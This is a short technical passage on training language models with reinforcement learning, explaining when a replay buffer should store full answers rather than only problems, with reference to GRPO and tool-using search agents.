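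New samples are often easier to obtain for a language model. It can return to the same problem and write 20 new answers, so the training program may only need to store the problem. Generating new answers takes more resources when the task involves tools. In an example from Ma and colleagues, one round of training for a search agent takes more than 5,000 searches.

If the buffer stored only problems and the model had completely lost a skill, every new answer would be wrong and GRPO would have no signal from which to relearn the skill. A stored correct answer could still be used for supervised training.
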